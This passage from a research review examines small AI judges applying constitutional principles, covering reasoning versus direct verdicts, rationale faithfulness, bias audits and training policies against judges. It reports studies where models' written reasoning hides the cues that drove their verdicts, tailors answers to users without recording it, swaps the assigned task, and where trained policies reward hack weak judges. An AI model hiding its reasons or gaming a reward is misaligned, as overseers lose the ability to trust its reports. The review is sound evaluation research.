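The third explanation is that reasoning can lead a judge to consider things that don't matter. In a multiple-choice question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the judge picked the better answer without reasoning. When it reasoned, it settled on a different option, criticized the better answer for leaving points unexplained, and chose the other answer. This example could equally show a lack of medical knowledge. The correct verdict was also partly luck, since the judge had favored the better answer in part for its extra detail. The paper doesn't count how often each of these patterns occurs, so the explanations are plausible readings of a few cases.

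The results on knowledge questions show that reasoning doesn't always help when a question has a correct answer. In JudgeBench these are college-level multiple-choice questions, so each has a correct option, but a judge can't derive a medical fact from the text alone. In mathematics, code and much of Chat Hard, it can work out the verdict from the prompt and the two answers. A safety verdict also depends on a rule, and a verdict on a nuanced principle may depend on a rule that nobody has spelled out.

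Reasoning doesn't always help on mathematics either. In *JudgeBoard*, Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked judges whether a single answer to a competition problem was right, without showing them the solution. They compared ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3 judges with 4B, 8B and 14B parameters on three topics. The reasoning version did better in five of the nine comparisons and worse in four, and its average was a quarter of a point lower. For the 14B judge, reasoning closed at most 8 percent of the gap to a 32B model on any topic.

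The prompt may explain part of this, because it already instructed every judge to work step by step, so the reasoning versions perhaps had little to add. The judges also saw only one answer at a time, and weak judges tended to accept it. The ordinary 14B judge approved about two thirds of the wrong algebra answers. When a judge compares two answers, a disagreement between them is at least a sign that one is probably wrong.

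### When the judge already has the answer

Laddha and colleagues found nearly the opposite in SLMJury, where 13 small judges gave both quick and reasoned verdicts. On mathematics, quick verdicts were more accurate for eight of the 13 judges. Reasoned verdicts were more accurate for eight of the 13 on general questions, which tested common sense, pronouns and popular misconceptions.

Those counts are weak evidence. If each judge's result were a coin flip, eight or more would favor quick verdicts about 29 percent of the time. But some individual effects were large. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B from 71.4 to 94.6 percent on WinoGrande, where a model must work out which person or thing a sentence refers to. On mathematics, the judges that did better with quick verdicts typically gained 2 to 7 points.

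These results probably differ from the Qwen3 studies mainly because every judge in this test had the correct answer in its prompt. For mathematics, the judge usually had a full worked solution as well, so it only needed to compare two final results, and a long chain of reasoning gave it more chances to go wrong. For the general questions, it had the correct option but no explanation, so it may have had more to work out by reasoning.

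SLMJury's main test therefore provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps with principles. If someone could put the correct reading of "most acceptable" into the prompt for each pair, they wouldn't need a judge to interpret it. Laddha and colleagues note that judging without a reference answer is harder, and that their findings may not extend to subjective evaluation.

Another of their experiments has a similar limitation. They added instructions to the prompt, such as asking the judge to be strict or lenient. The lenient instruction lowered the accuracy of an 8B Llama judge by 10 points and that of Qwen3-14B by only 0.1, which the team counts as robustness. That interpretation makes sense when an answer is simply right or wrong, but a judge applying a constitution is supposed to change its verdict when the instructions change. The test doesn't show whether a judge has good sense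 or is ignoring what it reads.

Reasoning made three of the five judges more sensitive to these instructions and two less sensitive. The largest change was in Phi-4-mini, a 3.8B model. The strict instruction lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points without reasoning and by 11.9 points with it.

In a smaller part of SLMJury, the judges rate quality from 1 to 5 without an answer key. Two of the judges, Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, are 14B models from Microsoft that differ mainly in their training to reason. The team measured how well each model's ratings matched a reference ranking, with 1 meaning a perfect match. On summaries, where the reference was human ratings, the ordinary model scored 0.52 and the reasoning model 0.48. On conversations, where the reference was the scores of two much larger models, the ordinary model scored 0.21 and the reasoning model 0.57.

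So the reasoning model agreed much more with other models and slightly less with people. The two tasks also differ in other ways, and the conversation test had only 80 items, so the source of the ratings may not fully explain the difference. Still, the difference is a reason to be cautious about tests like RewardAnything's, which use large models' verdicts as the reference.

### Judges that reason from a written policy

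The closest commercial counterpart to a judge with a constitution is a content moderation model that takes its rules from the prompt. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) covers two such models, with 120B and 20B parameters. OpenAI trained both to reason from a developer's policy and then label content under it. The developer can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort and change the rules without retraining the model.

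According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI's 120B safety model scored 46.3 percent on the company's internal test with multiple policies, and GPT-5 scored 43.2. TechInformed reports that the new models beat both GPT-5's thinking version and the gpt-oss models they came from. If that includes the 20B model, it must have scored above 43.2 percent, so it is probably no more than about 3 points behind a model six times its size.

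That gap would be small, but perhaps not because of reasoning. The original gpt-oss models reason too, so the improvement over them presumably came from training on policies. These figures also include no scores with reasoning switched off. Both models probably got more than half of the test wrong, although a test that combines several policies gives a judge more ways to fail.

OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples still do better on complex tasks. Perhaps the labels convey distinctions that the written policy leaves out. A developer could collect that many human labels for a public principle, but a constitution was meant to require far fewer.

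### When strong judges read the same rule differently

In the stress test of OpenAI's Model Spec by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, strong reasoning models often disagreed about what a rule requires, which suggests that a judge needs more than reasoning and ability. The three judges were Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement ranged from 67.5 percent between Claude and o3 to 76.8 percent between o3 and Gemini.

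Some of this is a difference in strictness, since Claude flagged 48.1 percent of the answers as problems and o3 flagged 35.5 percent. But strictness can't explain all of it. If each verdict counts as either a pass or a flag, Claude flagged and o3 passed about 23 percent of all the answers, while o3 flagged and Claude passed about 10 percent.

In one case, a parent asked a chatbot for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and it wrote a detailed one that omitted both. o3 ruled that the response complied with the Model Spec because nothing in the curriculum was false, while Claude ruled that it didn't because omitting two well-established theories made the curriculum less accurate. Both had reasoned about the same text, and neither had missed anything. They disagreed about whether a factual answer can omit important facts, and the Model Spec evidently didn't settle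 that for them.

In another case, o3 was the stricter judge. A user asked how a bank assesses loans, and the chatbot explained a simplified example. Claude passed the answer as educational, but o3 flagged it because it had no disclaimer about financial advice.

The Model Spec's rule to "assume an objective point of view" caused a kind of problem that principle 23 could easily share. A prompt asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market. Both argued reasonably, but both broke the rule. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues point out that a truly neutral position may not exist on questions like this.

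A clear rule can also fail to separate two answers. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others didn't, but the judges passed every answer. In Constitutional AI, the judge has to choose between two answers. If the principle doesn't favor either one, the label reflects the judge's own preferences but is treated as if it came from the constitution.

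### What clearer rules can fix

If unclear rules cause much of the disagreement, clarifying them should reduce it even with the same judges. In one of two tests of this idea, He and colleagues told each model in their panel how to interpret the five rules on which the models disagreed most. They adapted 12 sets of instructions from the methods courts use to interpret statutes. For example, a narrow reading keeps to the rule's text, while a broad one follows its purpose.

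For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no such instructions. By default, all the models tended to read rules broadly, some more than others, though a few rules were read narrowly by most models. Swapping one judge for another can therefore change what a rule means in practice, even if both judges are equally capable.

The other approach was to rewrite the rule. A 32B model judged the same chatbot answers 12 times, following a different method of interpretation each time, while a 7B model edited the rule to bring the verdicts together. The team measured disagreement as entropy, where p is the share of the 12 readings that gave each verdict:

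entropy = −sum over the verdicts of p · log₂(p)

Entropy is 0 when all 12 readings agree, 0.41 when one differs, and 1 when they split evenly. The rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity" averaged 0.413 over 5,000 conversations. After the team rewrote it to have the chatbot prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity, the average fell to 0.033. Entropy ended below 0.1 for all five rules that the team rewrote.

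The judge was the same model before and after, so changing a few words reduced the inconsistency without a larger judge or longer reasoning. This is good evidence that wording causes much of the inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are right.

One of the original rules required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The edited version requires only that it not promote or condone them. A judge could fail a pasta recipe under the original wording because the recipe doesn't oppose torture. The recipe passes under the edited version, as does nearly every other ordinary reply, which makes agreement easy. But a reply that describes torture with indifference might now pass too. He et al. had seven people compare the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning. They acknowledge that their method improves consistency but doesn't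 guarantee that an edited rule matches what its writers intended.

A simple experiment could show why a small judge makes errors. If the judge improves when it reasons under the original wording, the cause was too little reasoning. If it improves only when someone clarifies the rule, the cause was unclear wording. If it still fails with a clear rule and time to reason, as the 0.6B Qwen3 judge might, it lacks the ability. In Jayarao and colleagues' results, the 1.7B judge's errors on Safety seem to come mostly from a missing rule, and its errors on mathematics and code from too little reasoning.

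### Who decides what a public principle means

A good rubric can make a judge more consistent, but it shifts the work of interpreting the principle to whoever writes the rubric. Suppose a developer wants to help a small judge apply principle 23. The developer could write a rubric that rewards answers for following the evidence on factual questions and presenting the main positions on questions of value, or one that rewards answers for giving each side equal space. Both are defensible readings of "all sides". Even if the judge applied each rubric almost perfectly, it would prefer Answer A on the moon landing under the first and Answer B under the second.

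A benchmark built from either rubric would show that the small judge had caught up with a large one, but not that it had understood the public. The same is true of a long checklist like the one Gaebler and colleagues drew from Claude's constitution, because the people who write the items settle many questions before the judge sees an answer.

In law, agencies and legislatures clarify vague statutes, courts review how others apply them, and all three can consult records of what the drafters meant. He and colleagues argue that Constitutional AI lacks comparable safeguards, including any such record. Anthropic's public process left something close to one by keeping the original statements and the votes on them. Two of the three statements behind principle 23 mention politics. A rubric writer could reasonably infer that people wanted equal treatment for political disagreements and weren't thinking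 about the moon landing, but the participants never voted on that interpretation.

A developer could also ask a large model to write the rubric, which is easy but replaces the public's interpretation with the model's. Or the developer could take draft rubrics and sample cases back to the public. That would take longer, and people might disagree about what they meant. In that case no rubric could be faithful to everyone, and a soft label that reflects the disagreement would be more accurate than a clear rule.

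No study appears to have tested whether reasoning helps a small judge apply principles the public wrote. He et al. criticize some of those principles as vague but ran their experiments on rules adapted from Claude's constitution. Huang et al. trained a model on the public's principles but compared the finished models, not the judges. The Qwen3 studies used general benchmarks, which gave the judge no constitution to apply.

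A direct test would be fairly simple to set up. Several people would compare each pair of answers under one public principle, to measure how much they disagree. A small judge would then label the same pairs with and without reasoning, first under the original principle and then under a rubric the public had approved. A large judge would do the same for comparison. The hardest part would be finding enough pairs where the principle favors the answer most judges would otherwise reject.

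## Does the written reasoning produce the verdict or justify it?

A judge that reasons before its verdict leaves a written record, which is part of its appeal for a public constitution. Someone who wants to know how the judge applied principle 23 can read its stated reasons for preferring one answer to the other. But the record helps only if those reasons determined the verdict.

Suppose a user asks whether their town should close its main street to cars. Answer A covers what shopkeepers, residents and disabled visitors stand to gain or lose. Answer B gives only the arguments for closing it. Under Principle 23, an answer should give balanced information that reflects all sides, so A fits better.

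One judge correctly picks A but for the wrong reasons, citing its clear headings and friendly tone. It would probably pick a one-sided answer with better headings next time. Another judge's prompt includes a note that an urban planner wrote B. The judge picks B and writes that B treats the subject in more depth, but without the note it picks A. Its verdict is rationalized, meaning that the judge reached it for one reason and explained it by another. A third judge reasons soundly that A is more balanced because it covers three groups while B covers one side, but then outputs B.

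A reader can spot a verdict that doesn't match its reasoning by comparing the two, but has to know the right reasons to spot wrong ones. Even careful reading may not expose a verdict that was reached for some other reason and justified afterward, because the explanation can still make sense. Detecting that requires changing the suspected cause and checking whether the verdict changes too.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

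In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for judges that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, began with 1,000 comparisons in which experts had picked the better of two answers and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons, keeping those that pointed to something specific in the answers and dropping general impressions. The team then kept only the comparisons with three to seven reasons.

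A judge under test lists its five main reasons and then gives its verdict. A second model compares each of these with each human reason and scores the match from 0 (missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (the same point with the same evidence). Each reason can count only once, so one broad remark can't match several human reasons. If s(i, j) is the score for human reason i and judge's reason j, then for one comparison

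rationale consistency = largest possible total of s(i, j) / number of human reasons

The judge's overall figure is the average over all comparisons.

In one example, a user wanted short ads for a product called Tips, with a 100-character limit. The experts preferred response B and made four points: response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and ran over 100 characters, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but its reasons were that B announced its ads were under 100 characters and used emoji, which matched none of the experts' points. The larger o3 checked the length and identified both the missing name and B's omission, matching three of the four points for a score of 0.75.

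In a test of 19 models, o3-mini agreed with the experts' verdicts about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. Gemini 3 Flash likewise did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but much worse on rationale consistency, where even the best models scored only about 0.4. A small judge that matches a large one on verdicts may therefore still give worse reasons. The team calls this mismatch deceptive alignment, but it may not involve deception. For example, a judge that praises a response's emoji may simply have failed to count its characters.

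Training can make the reasons worse. The usual reward, like the one for J1, depends only on the verdict. When Wang and colleagues trained a judge that way, its rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211, and from 0.239 to 0.168 on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. The team thinks that careful checking adds little reward when a simpler cue usually leads to the same verdict, so the judge gradually stops checking.

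Their alternative multiplies the usual reward for a correct verdict by a rationale reward, which is higher when the judge's list matches more of the human reasons and puts the matches nearer the top. At each matching reason, software calculates the share of the list so far that matches. It then adds these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the rationale reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If its first two match, the rationale reward is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The judge gets no reward if its verdict is wrong or none of its reasons match.

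| Judge | Reward during training | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

With the combined reward, the 14B judge outperformed the 30B judge trained on verdicts alone, though the 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it isn't clearly the larger judge. Rationale consistency rose to 0.372, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. A policy trained with the improved 30B judge scored 69.1 on a creative writing test, compared with 62.0 for one trained with the verdict-only version.

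The team also tried rewarding only the reasoning, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted it. Rewarding good reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that the verdict will follow from it.

The gains were uneven, which matters for public principles. On RM-Bench, the 30B judge improved by 6 points on chat and not at all on safety. On creative writing, where quality is more a matter of taste, rationale consistency rose only from 0.239 to 0.253. The consistency measure also favors concrete faults, because GPT-5 had filtered out general impressions. If someone prefers an answer because the other one sounds condescending, the filter may remove that reason, though it could be the right one under a principle about respect.

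A high score doesn't show that the listed reasons decided the verdict. A judge could learn to list the reasons people usually give and still choose answers by length.

### Cues that go unmentioned

Researchers first studied this problem in models that answer questions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a hidden cue could change a model's answer while its written reasoning gave other grounds. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews later studies. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning seemed less faithful in larger models. Chen, Benton and colleagues found that when reasoning models used a hint, their written reasoning mentioned it well under 20 percent of the time. Rewarding correct answers made such mentions more common at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

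According to the same review, models rely on their reasoning more when a problem takes a lot of computation or when they have been trained to reason. Applying a nuanced principle rarely takes much calculation, so a verdict may depend less on the written reasoning than the answer to a math problem does. A judge trained to reason might rely on it more than an ordinary model would.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges choose between answers to factual questions and between pieces of creative writing. Each text carried an invented label, such as one dating it to 1950 or 2025. The team swapped the labels, measured how much each judge's choices shifted, and checked whether its explanations mentioned the labels.

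Labels such as a recent date shifted the judges' choices on factual questions by 18 percentage points on average, and 10 percent of explanations mentioned the label. On creative writing, where no fact settles the answer, the shift was 23 points and only 2 percent of explanations mentioned the label. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 points toward the one with the recent date, and it never mentioned the date. But the judges wrote their short explanations after choosing, so the explanations couldn't have produced the verdicts.

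### A causal test on small judges

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared several ways of reasoning in five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main test, one language model wrote two versions of the same summary, so neither was really better. Two people checked 100 pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92. Labels attributed the first summary to a language model and the second to an older program that extracts sentences from the source.

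The judge received each pair of summaries without labels, with the original labels, with the labels swapped, or with badges that sounded credible but meant nothing. In a fifth condition, it gave a verdict under swapped labels and was then given the original ones. Since the summaries stayed the same, any consistent change in the verdicts had to come from the labels.

The team tried three prompts. In the basic one, they asked the judge for a verdict and a short explanation. In the structured one, they told it to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, which they call proof before preference, the judge had to write notes on each criterion and support them with quotations. It couldn't change the notes afterward and had to base its scores and verdict on them alone.

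The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred the first summary, before and after the team labeled it as written by a language model.

| Judge | Basic, no labels | Basic, labels | Structured, no labels | Structured, labels | Locked notes, no labels | Locked notes, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 97 | 680 | 34 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 110 | 660 | 37 | 42 |
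| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 206 | 920 | 93 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 168 | 867 | 58 | 68 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 142 | 805 | 50 | 51 |

The labels moved 29 to 49 percent of verdicts toward the first summary with the basic prompt, 55 to 71 percent with the structured prompt, and at most 1 percent with locked notes. Judges given the structured prompt called most pairs a tie without labels but usually picked a winner with them.

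Tapwal and colleagues also report how much of the total movement went toward the summary the label favored:

anchoring = rise for favored summary / (rise for favored summary + rise for other summary + rise in ties)

The anchoring score is the favored summary's share of the verdicts gained by either summary, with losses counted as zero. It can mislead when the verdict counts barely change. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.77 with locked notes, but the favored summary gained only 10 verdicts in 1,000 and the other gained 3.

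A cue can change the stated reasons even when it doesn't change the verdict. The team looked at pairs on which the verdict stayed the same and measured how much the explanation's meaning changed, from 0 (not at all) to 1. When they padded one summary with redundant text, explanations changed by 0.14 to 0.18 with the basic prompt, 0.22 to 0.28 with the structured one and 0.08 to 0.11 with locked notes. Between 48 and 70 percent of the explanations from the structured prompt used language that fitted the padding.

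After learning the original labels, judges with the basic or structured prompt changed 76 to 85 percent of the verdicts they had given under swapped labels. Judges with locked notes changed 5 to 22 percent.

The study covers only summaries and reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs. Chance could move counts like these by about 4 points, far less than the shifts with the basic and structured prompts. Still, other tasks or wordings might give different results. The results for swapped labels are also hard to interpret because the formula and the tables define the favored summary differently.

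The structured prompt may not have tested reasoning before the verdict. The paper describes notes and scores that precede the decision, but the printed prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. If the judges followed that order, the result is a reason to be wary of judges that justify a choice they have already made.

Locked notes kept verdicts stable largely by producing ties on 82 to 94 percent of the pairs without labels. A tie is the right verdict on two nearly identical summaries, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same judges would still notice a real difference, such as one answer leaving out the objections to closing a street.

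### Do reasoning models disclose more?

Reasoning models write their reasoning before their answer, so the reasoning could shape it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of these models, with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. The models answered questions that depended on values, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also revealed the user's leanings, either in a plain summary or through raw material such as emails and browser history.

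The team kept cases in which the model took a stance with the cue but had not committed itself without it. Between 43 and 58 percent of these answers followed the user's leanings, depending on how the cue arrived. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. The rate of unrecorded tailoring is

unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

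All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, and also when the cue came from a tool, such as an email search, instead of the user's message. Telling the models to credit their sources, or warning them that a monitor would read their reasoning, didn't reliably fix this. More reasoning effort reduced unrecorded tailoring in OpenAI's two gpt-oss models but not in DeepSeek V4 Pro or Inkling.

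These models were answering questions rather than acting as judges, but a Constitutional AI judge also reads a conversation that may reveal the user's politics. It could favor the answer that fits the user's views and then defend its choice as balanced.

### Steadier verdicts under pressure

The best evidence that reasoning produces the verdict is that it can make a judge harder to sway. Jayarao and colleagues, whose accuracy results favored reasoning mainly outside safety, also added cues to a sample of 1,000 comparisons given to the 4B Qwen3 judge. They swapped the order of the answers, claimed that 90 percent of people preferred one answer, named an answer's supposed author, or added irrelevant facts. In a separate test, they lengthened the worse answer. The table shows how consistent the judge's verdicts were.

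| Planted cue | Without thinking (%) | With thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped positions | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Supposed majority opinion | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Named author | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Demographic identity | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Irrelevant facts | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Longer worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Thinking helped on average against every cue, but most of the benefit came from mathematics and code, where consistency rose by an average of 13 points across the first five cues. The average gain was 5 points on Chat Hard, 2 on Safety and almost nothing on ordinary chat. When the supposed author was named on Chat Hard, the thinking judge was slightly less consistent than the non-thinking one, at 83.7 percent against 85.7 percent. A judge that has worked out the answer to an equation has a good reason to ignore what 90 percent of people supposedly think, but it has less basis for doing so when deciding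 which reply is more respectful.

Newer judges still have the problem. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), five 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, changed a median of 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that confident claims swayed even judges that could inspect the evidence themselves, especially when the claims were credited to a domain expert. A prompt that asserted a fault swayed them far more than one that asked them to check for it.

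Legal disputes are a closer match for nuanced principles. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had disagreed. Four models of varying skill wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 judge configurations decided the cases. Chance determined which advocate argued which side, so a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments should have let each advocate win about half the time. For two advocates with m₁ and m₂ wins in n trials,

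persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / (2n)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the judge's score is 50/200, or 0.25, out of a maximum of 0.5. The judges' average scores across all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

Neither size nor reasoning reliably reduced persuadability. More reasoning lowered it in five of six comparisons among large commercial judges, but raised it in the small commercial judges and several open ones. The only statistically significant difference was in GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model whose persuadability rose from 0.080 with minimal reasoning to 0.135 with medium. Larger commercial judges were mostly less persuadable than smaller ones from the same family, but Qwen3-32B was more persuadable than Qwen3-8B.

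A low persuadability score can also mean that a judge can't tell good arguments from bad ones. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5-nano had the lowest score of all, yet swapping the order of the arguments changed 57.8 percent of its verdicts, compared with 31.0 percent with medium reasoning. Reasoning seems to have made this judge more persuadable by helping it recognize the stronger argument.

Size had a clearer effect when the judge heard only an argument against its initial view. In those trials, GPT-5-nano switched sides 82 percent of the time with minimal reasoning and 70 percent with medium, while GPT-5.1 switched 19 percent of the time with low reasoning and 17 percent with medium. Reasoning made less difference overall. The reasoning version was harder to persuade in 19 of 30 comparisons.

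In the legal results, the version with more reasoning changed its verdict more often when the order changed in seven of ten pairs of judges, though usually by only a few points. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 28.4 to 31.0 percent. This differs from the Qwen3-4B judge's large gain in consistency. On hard questions of interpretation, a small judge may find a new argument for whichever side the order favors.

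Even a consistent judge can give false reasons for its verdicts. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will pass every test that swaps the answers' positions or adds a fake majority opinion, and it can explain each choice by calling the chosen answer more balanced. These tests show that position and majority opinion had little effect on the verdict, but not what determined it.

### Auditing how a judge applied a principle

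An auditor can still learn a lot from a judge's written reasoning. If the judge writes that "all sides" means equal space for each side, the auditor has found a reading that the public may not have intended, which is worth fixing even if it didn't decide this verdict. A good reading of the principle is weaker evidence about the judge, because the judge may have chosen its verdict for another reason.

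*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it, so mentioning a cue doesn't prove that the cue affected the verdict. In Marioriyad and colleagues' factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46 percent of its explanations, but swapping the ethnicities shifted its choices by only 3 points, so an audit based only on mentions would have overstated its bias.

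The auditor also needs the original principle and both answers. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes cases in which Claude's reasoning looked responsible, but the model had replaced its assigned task with a safety evaluation. A judge could do the same with principle 23 by arguing carefully about which answer is safer when the principle asks which is more balanced. The paper also reports that models almost always did the assigned task when they reasoned explicitly toward it, so verdicts that don't match their reasoning may be fairly rare. Suttle and Lillis saw some in their legal cases but didn't count them.

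A developer with hundreds of thousands of comparisons would probably want another model to read the reasoning. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna look for answers tailored to the user's preferences. Given both the reasoning and the answer, it achieved an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5. Including the reasoning raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue to those preferences was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool.

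A small auditor may be even less reliable. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gpt-oss-20b looked for reasoning that credited a hint with influencing the answer. Human labels confirmed only 36 percent of the cases it flagged, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o. *C2-Faith* (2026) found that judges were much worse at locating a faulty step than at noticing that one existed, and that they overrated reasoning with missing steps. Fluency also affects judges' verdicts. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, inserting true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning made nearly all judges more likely to reject the answer.

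A better audit would change the input and check whether the verdict changes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated version, in which a model proposes factors that might matter, software varies them, and the system reports those that change decisions but aren't mentioned in the reasoning. In a loan-approval task, the system found such a factor in Claude Sonnet 4's decisions.

An auditor could vary the principle in the same way. For the question about the main street, they could replace principle 23 with a rule that favors a firm recommendation, which should make B the better answer. If the judge still picks A, the verdict probably doesn't depend on the principle, even if the reasoning quotes it.

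## What happens when a model is trained against a small reasoning judge

An audit tests a judge on answers that someone selected. In training, the policy supplies the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the ones the judge scores highly more common. A judge's mistake that was rare in the audit can therefore become frequent in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that good predictions on one distribution of answers don't guarantee good behavior on the distribution that optimization produces.

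Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 9 and gives a 9 to one kind of bad answer and a 6 to everything else. The starting policy writes the bad kind only once in 1,000 answers, so the flaw barely affects the judge's test accuracy. If the penalty for moving away from the starting policy has a third of the reward's weight, the policy that best trades off reward against the penalty multiplies the odds of the bad kind by e^9, or about 8,100, and writes it 89 percent of the time. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the policy learns to score well with the judge without writing better answers.

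A judge's worst flaw isn't always the one that does the damage, because the policy also has to stumble on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two factors:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the flaw × chance that the judge accepts them

With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 2 percent of answers and that the judge accepts 60 percent of the time earns about 3 undeserved rewards per step. A flaw that appears in 0.5 percent of answers and that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time earns about 1. Lyu and colleagues taught a small policy to produce various flawed answers to mathematics problems at controlled rates, then trained it against seven judges. In all 12 of the main runs where the policy exploited a flaw, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure, meaning the flaw's frequency multiplied by the judge's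 acceptance rate. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. The researchers also compared two related judges with test accuracies of 97.9 and 93.3 percent. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

Judges with similar accuracy can also have opposite effects on a policy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a specialized reasoning judge. Their accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. When each judge supervised the training of an 8B policy, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose.

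Test accuracy still has some value. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that a high test score is necessary for good training but not sufficient. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some errors do no harm in training or even help. Accuracy weighted by the likely harm of each error usually predicted the trained policy's quality better, though sometimes still weakly.

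### Small judges trained on a larger judge's scores

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, directly tested whether small judges that reason are better for training other models than small judges that don't. Their reference judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, set to reason at length. It scored answers from 0 to 9, mainly for how precisely they followed the user's instruction, then for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The team used about 164,000 of these judgments to train Qwen3 models as judges.

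The direct judges, with 1.7B to 14B parameters, learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, with 1.7B to 8B, first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference score)² / 81

A judge that is 3 points off still receives a reward of 0.89, while one that gives no valid score receives −1. This second stage mainly fixed formatting, reducing the share of malformed outputs from 5 to 10 percent to less than 1 percent. Most of the reasoning judges' judging ability therefore seems to have come from the imitation stage.

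The team then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with a small judge's scores as the only reward. Each reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, small judges did best in this format without reasoning, so the comparison was fair to the direct judges. At intervals, the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

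Every policy trained on a direct judge ended up reward hacking. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the fall. Penalizing the Llama policy for moving away from its starting point didn't help at any of the four strengths tested.

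The policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also got nearly perfect scores from their own judges, but their scores from the reference judge kept rising. By the reference judge's scores alone, training against a 4B judge that reasoned produced better policies than training against a 14B judge that didn't. The 1.7B reasoning judge was too weak to keep its policies improving. They reached a higher peak than the policies trained against the 1.7B direct judge and fell less sharply, but they still got worse as training went on.

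The pattern also held in a smaller trial where the judge compared two answers, as judges usually do in Constitutional AI. An 8B direct judge agreed with the reference judge's choices 90.0 percent of the time, and an 8B reasoning judge agreed 94.8 percent of the time. The Llama policy trained against the direct judge ended up reward hacking, while the one trained against the reasoning judge kept improving.

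### What the reasoning judges needed

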